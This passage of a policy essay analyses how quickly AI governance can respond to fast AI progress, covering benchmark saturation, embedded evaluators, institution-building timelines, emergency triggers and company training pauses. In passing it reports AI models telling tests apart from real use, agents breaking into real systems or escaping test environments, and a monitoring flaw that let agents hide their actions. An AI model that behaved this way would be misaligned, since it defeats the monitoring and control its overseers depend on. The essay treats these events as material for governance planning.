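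The first full edition included evidence up to 5 December 2024 and was published on 29 January 2025. In those eight weeks OpenAI announced test results for a much stronger model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about it. By the time the second edition came out, the evidence in the first was fourteen months old. Averaged over the time between the two editions, the evidence was eight months old. If the whole field now moves twice as fast as before, as METR estimates Anthropic does, eight months bring as much progress as sixteen months once did.

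Some of the report's findings stay useful longer than its examples. According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, one such finding is that safety tests before release increasingly fail to predict how models behave in use, partly because models can distinguish tests from actual use. A government would still be right to act on this finding nine months later, but a list of the tasks that agents could complete would be a poor guide by then.

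### How quickly tests wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets people compare AI models. It is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, because it can then no longer show which of them is more capable or how fast they are improving. Three demanding benchmarks reached or approached their limits in 2026:

| Benchmark | Earlier result | Later result | What changed in between |
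|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | A corrected set of 43 problems replaced the original 50 |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar game-like puzzles | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Nothing in the standard set-up |
| METR's software tasks | About 5 hours, January 2026 | At least 16 hours, May 2026 | A correction in March cut recent values by up to 20% |

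Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems and published the corrected problems in June 2026. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new Tier 4 set. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrected problems lasted about three months, compared with eleven for the original problems before Epoch replaced them.

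A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and manages its memory and tools. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the fair basis for comparison with other models, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. An institute that ran only the standard version would have badly underestimated what the model could do with OpenAI's own tools.

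METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its test suite contains too few longer tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in May, barely three months after METR had updated the suite. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the runs.

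The share of a benchmark that the best model fails is a rough measure of the benchmark's remaining value. For ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, this share fell from 99.5% in March to 70% in late July and 37% in early September, which gives a half-life of about five months. In the timing model, a benchmark with that half-life would keep only 4% of its value if transformative AI arrived two years after the benchmark's release. The measure is rough because evaluators learn little about which model is better when every model scores near zero, and because they can still use a saturated benchmark to see when cheaper or openly available models catch up with the leaders.

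### What lasts longer than a test

The expertise of the people who write and run tests stays useful longer than the tests. The experts who met weekly for the pilot learned how their colleagues worked and tried out each other's software, and they could use that knowledge to test future models. Agreements on who may see a secret model, on what equipment and under what rules, can also stay useful after any set of test questions is outdated.

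Testing methods also remain useful over time, though not indefinitely. In the exercise on agents, technical faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40% of the hacking tasks that the models failed. Checking the records for such faults will remain good practice for any model. In the same exercise, doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes, but UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot answering one user, which misses much of what an agent does.

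Governments should therefore fund the ability to replace tests as well as the tests themselves. Adan and colleagues report that twelve evaluation projects in Africa all ran on temporary grants, credits or arrangements. They note that skills tend to disappear when a project ends unless a permanent institution keeps them.

It is less clear whether a loose network is the best way to preserve this ability. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argued in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) that only distributed cooperation could keep up with AI, because several groups can work in parallel and the failure of one doesn't stop the rest. The three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 fit that view, but the gap since then doesn't. A network with no duty to produce anything can also slow down without anyone deciding it should. The US took no part in the exercise on agents, although most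 of the leading companies are American.

### Models that stay inside the company

Governments have usually tested new models shortly before release. In its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given the American and British institutes early versions of o3 so they could test its cyber and biological abilities. This arrangement works well if the model about to be released is the company's most capable.

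That was not the case at Anthropic in 2026, where METR assessed three recent models that the company had not released. Staff who used the most capable one estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. Such self-reports are unreliable, so 12 is probably too high. Still, staff were doing research with unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress never sped up, apart from one jump.

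The delay before outsiders can test a model matters more as models improve faster. Suppose a company trains a new model every two months, uses each one internally right away, and lets outsiders test it six months later. By then, the company is using a model three generations newer. If takeoff shortens the cycle to ten days and the delay stays the same, the testers are about eighteen generations behind. A company in that position may never release its best models, because they could be worth more for internal research than as products. Tests that begin only when a company plans a release would then miss those models.

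Even evaluators with good access can warn late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold at the time. The public learned of this possibility 113 days after 15 July. A response time of 113 days would leave 69% of a measure's value in a one-year takeoff and none in a 30-day takeoff. METR's staff may have formed their view of the threshold well before they published it, so a private warning could have come sooner.

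### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised independent evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House document. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the document's pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

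Anthropic acted first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's promise, that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. These terms are stronger than those for METR's study of research speed, which began earlier and let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public.

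METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic had earlier named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had written in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company.

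OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look at training, tests and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits of their work.
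- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

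Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce can't publish its findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but this point comes from Apollo's own announcement.

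In October, before the work began, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, but whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

Embedded evaluators have a short lead time, as the 33 and 65 days show, and they can examine a model that its developer never releases. Both features suit short timelines and fast takeoffs. However, the arrangements could end soon, since Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months unless OpenAI agrees to extend them. They are also not yet an international measure. The evaluators are private organisations working inside two American companies, and foreign governments may learn only what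 they publish.

### Decisions that must be made within weeks

A government might have two or three weeks to decide whether to ask a company to stop using a new model for research. The yearly report would be useful background, but its writers could not have examined the model. A joint exercise like the one on agents would finish too late. Smaller outside assessments have been quicker, though still not quick enough:

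| Assessment | Days from start to publication | Value kept in a one-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | 37 | 90% |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | 85 | 77% |
| Joint exercise on agents | Up to about 150 | At least 59% |

None of them would be useful in a 30-day takeoff. The first figure is the time from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, to 26 August, when the investigators published. The second is based on the starting date in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which puts METR's staffing at about two and a half full-time people.

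In an emergency, evaluators should give a warning before they publish their findings. An evaluator already inside a company may notice a problem on the first day but need weeks to document it. The evaluator's contract could allow them to warn a national institute privately within a day and send the evidence later. That institute could then alert other members of the network, if they had agreed beforehand how to handle a company's secrets.

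Evaluators can also start with less testing. France's institute recommends first asking which result would change the decision, then running light tests to see whether anything needs investigating, according to UK AISI's summary of its advice. For the decision about the new model, a team might test only whether it can finish a week of research without help. The yearly report also has a shorter format. Two brief updates came out between the full editions, in October and November 2025.

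Suppose the institutes have a set of unpublished tasks ready and a company has already agreed to run them on every new internal model. If the tests take two days, human review of the worrying cases takes five days, and sending the warning takes one day, governments hear after eight days. With 22 days left in a 30-day takeoff, the test would keep 73% of its value. If the institutes first had to negotiate access for 33 days, as long as Anthropic took to act on Amodei's promise, the test would keep none of its value.

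This speed depends on automatic scoring, which is still unreliable. In the exercise on agents, the two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and they were too lenient in most languages. Adan and colleagues note that the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. If alignment is hard, AI judges may also be dishonest, as may AI systems that check verification hardware.

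A quick test is better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test setting. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but if it fails, the evaluators may have used the wrong harness or the model may have recognised the test, and they need time to find out which. A government that must decide within weeks could agree in advance that a worrying result leads to a pause and that a good result only lets the slower tests continue.

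## Institutions and legal powers built in advance

A worrying test result leads to a pause only if the company chooses to stop or someone has the authority to make it stop. Few governments have that authority over a model still in development. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a UN scientific panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models. Governments could build the necessary institutions and pass the necessary laws before they need them, but this has often taken years.

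### How long institutions have taken

In this table, an institution's start date is the date of the first formal proposal or commitment. It counts as working when its rules first take effect or it publishes its first findings.

| Institution | Start | Agreement | Working | Time from start to working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953: President Eisenhower proposes it | October 1956: states approve its statute | July 1957: the statute takes effect | 3 years 8 months |
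| Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | March 1985: states adopt a framework convention without limits | September 1987: states agree on limits | January 1989: the protocol takes effect | 3 years 9 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023: the government funds a taskforce | November 2023: the taskforce becomes an institute | May 2024: first published test results | 1 year 1 month |
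| UN scientific panel on AI | September 2024: UN members commit themselves to it | August 2025: the General Assembly sets its terms | July 2026: first report | 1 year 9 months |
| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021: the European Commission proposes the law | December 2023: political agreement | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act, fines for makers of general-purpose models | As above | As above | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
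| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | As above | As above | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months |

The IAEA, the Montreal Protocol and the first bans in the AI Act rest on treaties or statutes, and each took a little under four years. These figures understate the time involved. The IAEA had no general rules for inspections until 1961, and chemists had warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy ozone, eleven years before the framework convention. The table also leaves out failures such as the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which never won Soviet agreement.

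A law's requirements can also be delayed after it has passed. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027. It also gave makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, until August 2028, a year longer than before. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* had warned that the Act would be difficult to amend, but the EU amended it before these duties began.

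### Why the fast ones were fast

Ministers set up the UK institute without a new law, by placing it inside an existing department and using money they already controlled. Their deadline was the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. This was faster than passing a law, but it left the institute with no power to demand anything, so it tests the models that companies agree to show it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres also gave the UN panel a deadline, asking its forty members to report within a few months, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva (United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report 120 days later. Existing UN bodies had already reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, so the panel didn't have to start with recruitment (United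 Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*).

The UN's AI panel is also designed to avoid the slowest steps of older scientific bodies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments review the climate panel's drafts and approve its summaries, and each assessment round takes six to seven years. The AI panel summarises existing research every year and works independently of governments. It can also publish short briefs between reports, though these receive less scientific scrutiny.

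Oweke adds that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution. This saved time but left the experts to settle their own working methods. That is acceptable for a body that only gives advice, but it would be much riskier for one with inspectors, because a state that dislikes an inspection would exploit every gap in the rules.

Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol's limits took only nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987. The framework convention had already settled who would meet and how they could add a protocol. Having a framework doesn't guarantee such speed, and governments have found it much harder to agree on limits under the 1992 climate convention.

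### Radical Optionality

Building capacity first and deciding on rules later is the central idea of an influential proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they rapidly become able to regulate well. (Charlie Bullock is not the Bullock who compared governance strategies with Martin and Katzke.) Their case rests on four assumptions:

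- Transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should handle them.
- A technology of such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
- The capacity to govern it takes years to build, so governments can't wait until it exists.

They recommend several powers and preparations:

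- Companies would report sensitive information about their most advanced models to a government agency and publish the rest. Auditors would later check whether companies follow their own safety plans.
- Employees could warn a designated agency of a serious danger without fear of dismissal, even if nobody had broken a law.
- Some rules would take effect only after a specified event. Agencies would set and update the definition of an advanced model, because definitions in statutes soon become obsolete.
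- Governments would hire more experts than they currently need and test models themselves. In the United States, a reserve of specialists from companies could advise during an emergency.
- Government standards would help companies protect their models from theft.
- Agencies would share information securely with each other and with allied governments.

Winter and Bullock also oppose a broad ban on AI laws by American states before the federal government has a framework of its own.

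Most of this is national policy, but international agreements depend on it. The US–China incident channel can carry a warning only if a company has first told its own government. Winter and Bullock limit their international proposals mainly to allies. In a Lawfare interview summarised in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), they discuss building information channels among liberal democracies before anyone urgently needs them, but those channels would not reach China.

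### Are the burdens negligible?

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies, so that taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration dropped. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea.

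The claim is plausible for reporting, whistleblower protection and better pay for officials. It is weaker for audits, which Winter and Bullock admit are not quite as light. It would fail for monitoring that can detect and stop a dangerous system in a fast takeoff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's own monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. OpenAI also said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays". Governments can therefore learn a good deal while burdening companies little, but they probably can't gain the ability to intervene within days without a heavier burden.

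Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the money many times over. The sums are small by government standards. Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, writes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the counterpart of the UK institute, would need about $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the government's AI plan. But he expects a shortage of capable people more than of money, and people working on a useless measure can't also work on a better one. The 5% argument therefore justifies a large budget but doesn't help much in choosing what to build first.

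### Ten years, and years to prepare

Two of the four assumptions are that transformative AI may arrive within ten years and that governments need years to build capacity. If both are true, transformative AI may arrive before governments are ready.

Suppose transformative AI is certain to arrive within ten years and is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period. If governments started today, an institution that takes four years to build would have a 60% chance of being ready in time, compared with 90% for one that takes a year. Waiting two years to start would reduce the slower institution's chance to 40%. If instead half of the probability fell in the first three years and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven, the slower institution would have only a 43% chance even if governments started today.

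The two assumptions are therefore consistent, and together they are a strong reason to start immediately. But Winter and Bullock describe their steps as "helpful regardless of when and how transformative AI is developed". A step that takes four years can't fit that description, because it would be useless if transformative AI arrived in two.

Winter and Bullock say less about a second delay in their approach. A well-staffed agency that knows a model is dangerous may still lack the legal power to stop it until someone writes and passes a rule. The EU took two years and eight months to get from its proposal to a political agreement on the AI Act. Congress rarely legislates, as Winter and Bullock point out, and only 27 bills became law in 2023. A rule that takes two years to pass would be of little use in a six-month takeoff. Their conditional rules would solve much of this problem, because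 legislators would pass them in advance and they would take effect when triggered. On short timelines these rules may be the most valuable item on their list, though Winter and Bullock discuss them only briefly.

Winter and Bullock admit that preparation may at some point no longer be enough. They think substantive regulation could be both necessary and politically inevitable if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are already appearing. They also admit that most of their measures would be redundant if progress stalled. They don't offer a test for when preparation is no longer enough. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. A government that waits for certainty before it regulates could therefore act too late, even with excellent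 staff.

### Is the approach convenient for industry?

Critics can object that companies have good reason to like a strategy that postpones binding rules and has taxpayers pay most of the cost. *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Bullock, includes a segment on these "industry convenience concerns". A policy can suit both companies and the public, so the objection doesn't show that the measures are bad. But it is a reason to ask whether companies will still cooperate when governments want to use the institutions and legal powers they have built.

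Winter and Bullock reply in their essay that stricter policies, such as a treaty banning advanced AI development, have no realistic chance in the near future, and that people who want them can support the less strict measures and keep campaigning. Bullock (2026) concedes in a shorter article that the approach will not go far enough for people who are confident in strict regulation, but argues that it would still improve on the status quo.

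This reply works if small laws don't hinder larger ones, but they might, because Congress has so few chances to pass anything. After passing a reporting law, legislators could tell voters that they had dealt with AI and then ignore the subject for years. A reporting law could also help a stricter one pass by revealing dangers and creating an agency whose experts ask for more power. It is unclear which effect would be stronger. Including at least one binding trigger in the first law would guard against years of inaction, and companies' response to it would show whether they support the capacity to regulate or only the delay.

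Libertarians have the opposite worry, that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock can't rule this out but think elected officials can supervise the agency. Most of their measures gather information and build skills, which are harder to abuse than the power to close a company.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Governments can also shorten the delay by doing more of the work early. Chatham House, a research institute in London, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which governments draft in calm times and adopt when a crisis makes them willing. Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to chemicals that warm the climate. An American-led draft had been ready for years before other governments agreed to it.

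Such a draft is useful only if governments have already settled its scope, main obligations and wording, and outlined how to check compliance. The text must also be modular, so that negotiators can choose the parts that fit the crisis and amend them later. Finally, bodies must be ready to enforce it, preferably ones that already do similar work.

Chatham House suggests that governments could make progress in calm times by leaving the hardest disputes, such as who bears the costs and how much sovereignty each state gives up, until the agreement is up for approval. This would make a first draft easier, but governments would then have to settle those disputes during the crisis, when they have the least time. The problem would be especially serious for an AI agreement, because states disagree most about inspections and about who has to stop first. A draft that leaves out both might save only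 a few weeks of work on legal wording, with all the real negotiation still to be done.

The Kigali case also suggests that a draft speeds up agreement more than it speeds up the steps that follow. The amendment took effect in January 2019, more than two years after governments adopted it. An emergency AI agreement would have to apply provisionally from the day governments sign it, and each government would need to have the legal power to do that in advance.

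Watney wants the same preparation for national laws. Major American laws often pass soon after a shock, as the Patriot Act did after the September 11 attacks. If no tested proposals are ready when the next shock comes, he expects legislators to turn to panic measures, symbolic laws or rules written by industry. A prepared proposal also needs people who can explain it to both parties, since a law that only one party supports may not survive the next election.

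### Emergency powers and triggers

Emergency powers let a government act without first passing a new law. Chatham House proposes that these powers include rapid access to data and temporary limits on what a company may do. The powers would take effect automatically under conditions fixed in advance, and courts would supervise their use. Before an emergency, a government would need a law that defines the powers, a named official who may use them, a judge available at short notice, and engineers who know how to stop a model without causing more damage.

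Winter and Bullock deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They accept that the most dangerous scenarios call for quick executive action, but they fear that a government would use the same powers against its opponents. Their example is the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries against a domestic company over a contract. They note that one might want the government to be able to do exactly the same things in a real emergency.

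A faster takeoff makes this trade-off harder. In a slow takeoff, ordinary laws may work quickly enough that a government doesn't need sweeping emergency powers. In a fast one, emergency powers may be the only ones that work in time, but whoever controls the leading AI systems could also gain lasting power. Narrow powers that expire quickly look like the best compromise. For instance, a law might let an official suspend one training run for 14 days but not take over the company or change its model.

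A trigger fixed in advance can make such a power quicker to use and harder to abuse, because the official acts on an event rather than a personal judgement. OpenAI has a similar rule within the company. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system finds something concerning. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and means a pause should begin within about an hour of the finding.

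Such a trigger needs a reliable way to detect the event, a written threshold, a default action, and someone with the authority to carry it out, all in place beforehand. Detection may be the weakest of these. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organizations it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

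People can also ignore an alarm that works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how human reviewers dismissed warnings about some of the company's training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A government's trigger would be safer if a company's staff could not cancel it on their own.

Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Watney points out that safety researchers have reversed their opinion within a few years on whether models should be trained on texts about alignment research. A law that had required or banned such training might by now be a mistake. Triggers should therefore be events, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, and should lead to a temporary stop, since a mistaken two-week pause is easy to undo, unlike a permanent technical requirement.

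### Existing bodies and AI assistance

Governments can save time by giving new tasks to an existing institution instead of founding a new one. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA within a year. NASA could begin quickly because it took over the laboratories and roughly 8,000 employees of an older aviation agency.

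Chatham House suggests that the network of national AI testing institutes could host rapid-response teams. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. These bodies would not need a new treaty, but they would need a formal mandate, staff with security clearances, and access to company information before a crisis. One drawback is that existing bodies may be rivals. Oweke reports that UN agencies compete for money and mandates and sometimes give governments self-serving advice. Because of similar rivalry, two bodies might spend the first week of an AI emergency arguing over which should lead.

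Where no suitable body exists, Watney suggests building one outside government and attaching it to the state later. METR already works partly this way. A private body can hire faster and pay more, but governments would have to agree in advance on when it becomes a public body and what legal powers it then receives.

AI systems might speed up officials' work by summarising company reports, comparing test results or drafting orders. Winter and Bullock expect private governance organisations to adopt such tools more easily than government agencies will. Agencies would need secure computers for secret data, models they have already tested, and staff who can spot errors. They would also need a supplier other than the company under investigation, or at least a way to check that company's model against a rival's.

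Even excellent tools would speed up only part of the process. Suppose a decision takes 40 days, with 20 for analysis and 20 for consultation, votes and legal review. If AI makes the analysis ten times as fast, the decision still takes 22 days. To go much faster, the government would have to shorten the other steps by law, giving up some of the checks that protect people from a bad decision.

Winter and Bullock raise the possibility of limiting governments to AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This might make it less dangerous to give officials powerful tools, but someone would first have to develop a convincing test of whether a system would refuse.

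### States and companies in August and September 2026

Companies can stop much sooner than states can make them stop, because a few managers control the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several pauses in 2026:

| Company | What it stopped | Duration | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to its main training environments | About a month | 31 August |
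| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | During the pause; its end on 23 October |

The summer pauses followed incidents in which the companies' models broke into real computer systems. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had used the time to introduce real-time monitoring and better isolate its test environments. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in a campaign that began in April. A government agency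 would find it hard to reassign so many specialists in a few months.

OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it tested smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that many other tasks involving its Astra model were still waiting for more secure environments. The September pause followed another escape. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

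These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop major work within days and use the time productively, but much weaker evidence that companies would stop in a race. OpenAI chose when to resume in September and announced this 22 days after restarting. In a 30-day takeoff, most of the dangerous period could have passed before the public knew that training had resumed. A company's pause also doesn't bind its rivals, and a company that pauses for long might lose its lead.

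Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety first from coordination across the industry, which it says requires government and should be open to checks. It wants a lawful mechanism for this coordination as soon as possible. Legality matters because competition authorities might treat an agreement among companies to slow down as collusion. Winter and Bullock propose guidance or exemptions to protect companies that share safety information. A similar exemption could cover coordinated pauses, and a government could prepare it without deciding when anyone should pause.

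A state could combine its authority with companies' speed by legally requiring a company to pause after a listed event, without waiting for an order, and to notify an agency within a day. The agency would then decide only whether work may resume, so dangerous work would stay paused even if the decision took three weeks. Companies would bear the burden of the delay and press for quick answers, and the agency would need enough experts to give them. An international agreement could later require the same rule in every country with leading developers.

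### What could be ready within two years

Suppose governments decide at the start of 2027 and transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028. The judgements below rely on few precedents and assume that the governments involved are willing to act.

| Part | Useful within two years? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A new or larger testing institute | Yes | The UK institute published results after 13 months |
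| An international scientific panel | Yes, but only for advice | The UN panel reported about ten months after the General Assembly set its terms |
| Reporting and whistleblower laws | Probably | California's SB 53, a transparency law with some whistleblower protection, took about a year from introduction to effect |
| A compulsory pause after a listed event | Possibly | Companies already pause their own work, but governments need a law and evaluators |
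| Drafted agreements and exemptions | Yes as preparation; treaties take effect only if states then agree | The Kigali draft waited years for agreement |
| A broad statute with fines | Probably not | The EU needed more than five years to reach fines for makers of general-purpose models |
| A treaty body with inspectors | No, unless a crisis changes the usual pace | The IAEA took 3 years 8 months, and its general inspection rules took over three more |

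The parts that help early mostly produce information and advice. The exception is a compulsory pause, which could give a government control within two years because it relies on companies to act first. It therefore deserves more attention than the little it gets in current proposals.

Institutions that take longer to build are still worth starting if advanced AI is reasonably likely to arrive after 2030. Their builders can start with the parts that would be useful before the whole institution is ready. For example, an inspectorate could begin as a team that runs mock inspections of data centres, so that there would at least be people to send if an emergency agreement were reached in 2028.

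## When preparation does harm in a fast takeoff

Having inspectors ready for an emergency agreement in 2028 usually leaves governments better off, but not always. The inspectors might approve a project that becomes dangerous within days, or the other side might read their report and conclude that it is about to fall behind for good. Some harms depend heavily on takeoff speed, although the timing model treats harm as a fixed amount subtracted from a measure's value. Restraint may bind only careful developers, a slow alarm may falsely reassure officials, a warning may provoke a rival, and whoever holds emergency powers may use them for their own ends.

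The historical evidence for these harms is uneven. Inspections have misled governments, rulers have abused emergency powers many times, and states have sabotaged their rivals' weapons programmes. It is much less clear that a partial halt has ever left the world worse off than no halt, or that a safety measure has provoked an attack. None of these precedents unfolded as quickly as a fast takeoff would.

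### Restraint that binds only careful developers

If the careful developers are four months ahead of a careless one and pause for five months while it carries on, they end up a month behind. In a three-year takeoff, a month is about 3% of the total, and the careful developers have time to catch up. In a two-month takeoff, it is half, and the careless developer might reach superintelligence before anyone else has a system good enough to defend against it.

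Martin and his co-authors, who compared the three broad strategies, think a failed attempt at a moratorium may be much worse than no attempt, because it could ruin both alternatives. It could slow careful developers the most, which would delay the defences that cooperative development needs. A partial pause would also use up the lead that strategic advantage needs.

This harm occurs only if someone outside the pause is close behind the leaders and can continue without their help, since a follower that mostly copies the leaders' models would slow down too. The leaders must also actually be more careful than the follower, though any company can claim to be. And alignment must be feasible, since otherwise even a partial delay is a gain. The harm is probably greatest when alignment succeeds only if developers are careful.

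The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose would meet the first condition, because Congress can't directly bind Chinese developers. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) put China about six months behind the United States. If that is still right, a 90-day wait could use up to half of the American lead, and a second wait before the next generation of models could use up the rest. The loss would be smaller if the companies kept making progress by other means during the wait.

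Supporters of a moratorium can answer that followers have reasons to join. Martin and his co-authors themselves argue that if AI carries even a few percent risk of existential catastrophe, it is rational for nearly every government that cares about its citizens to sign a binding halt. But a fast takeoff leaves little time to persuade governments of this.

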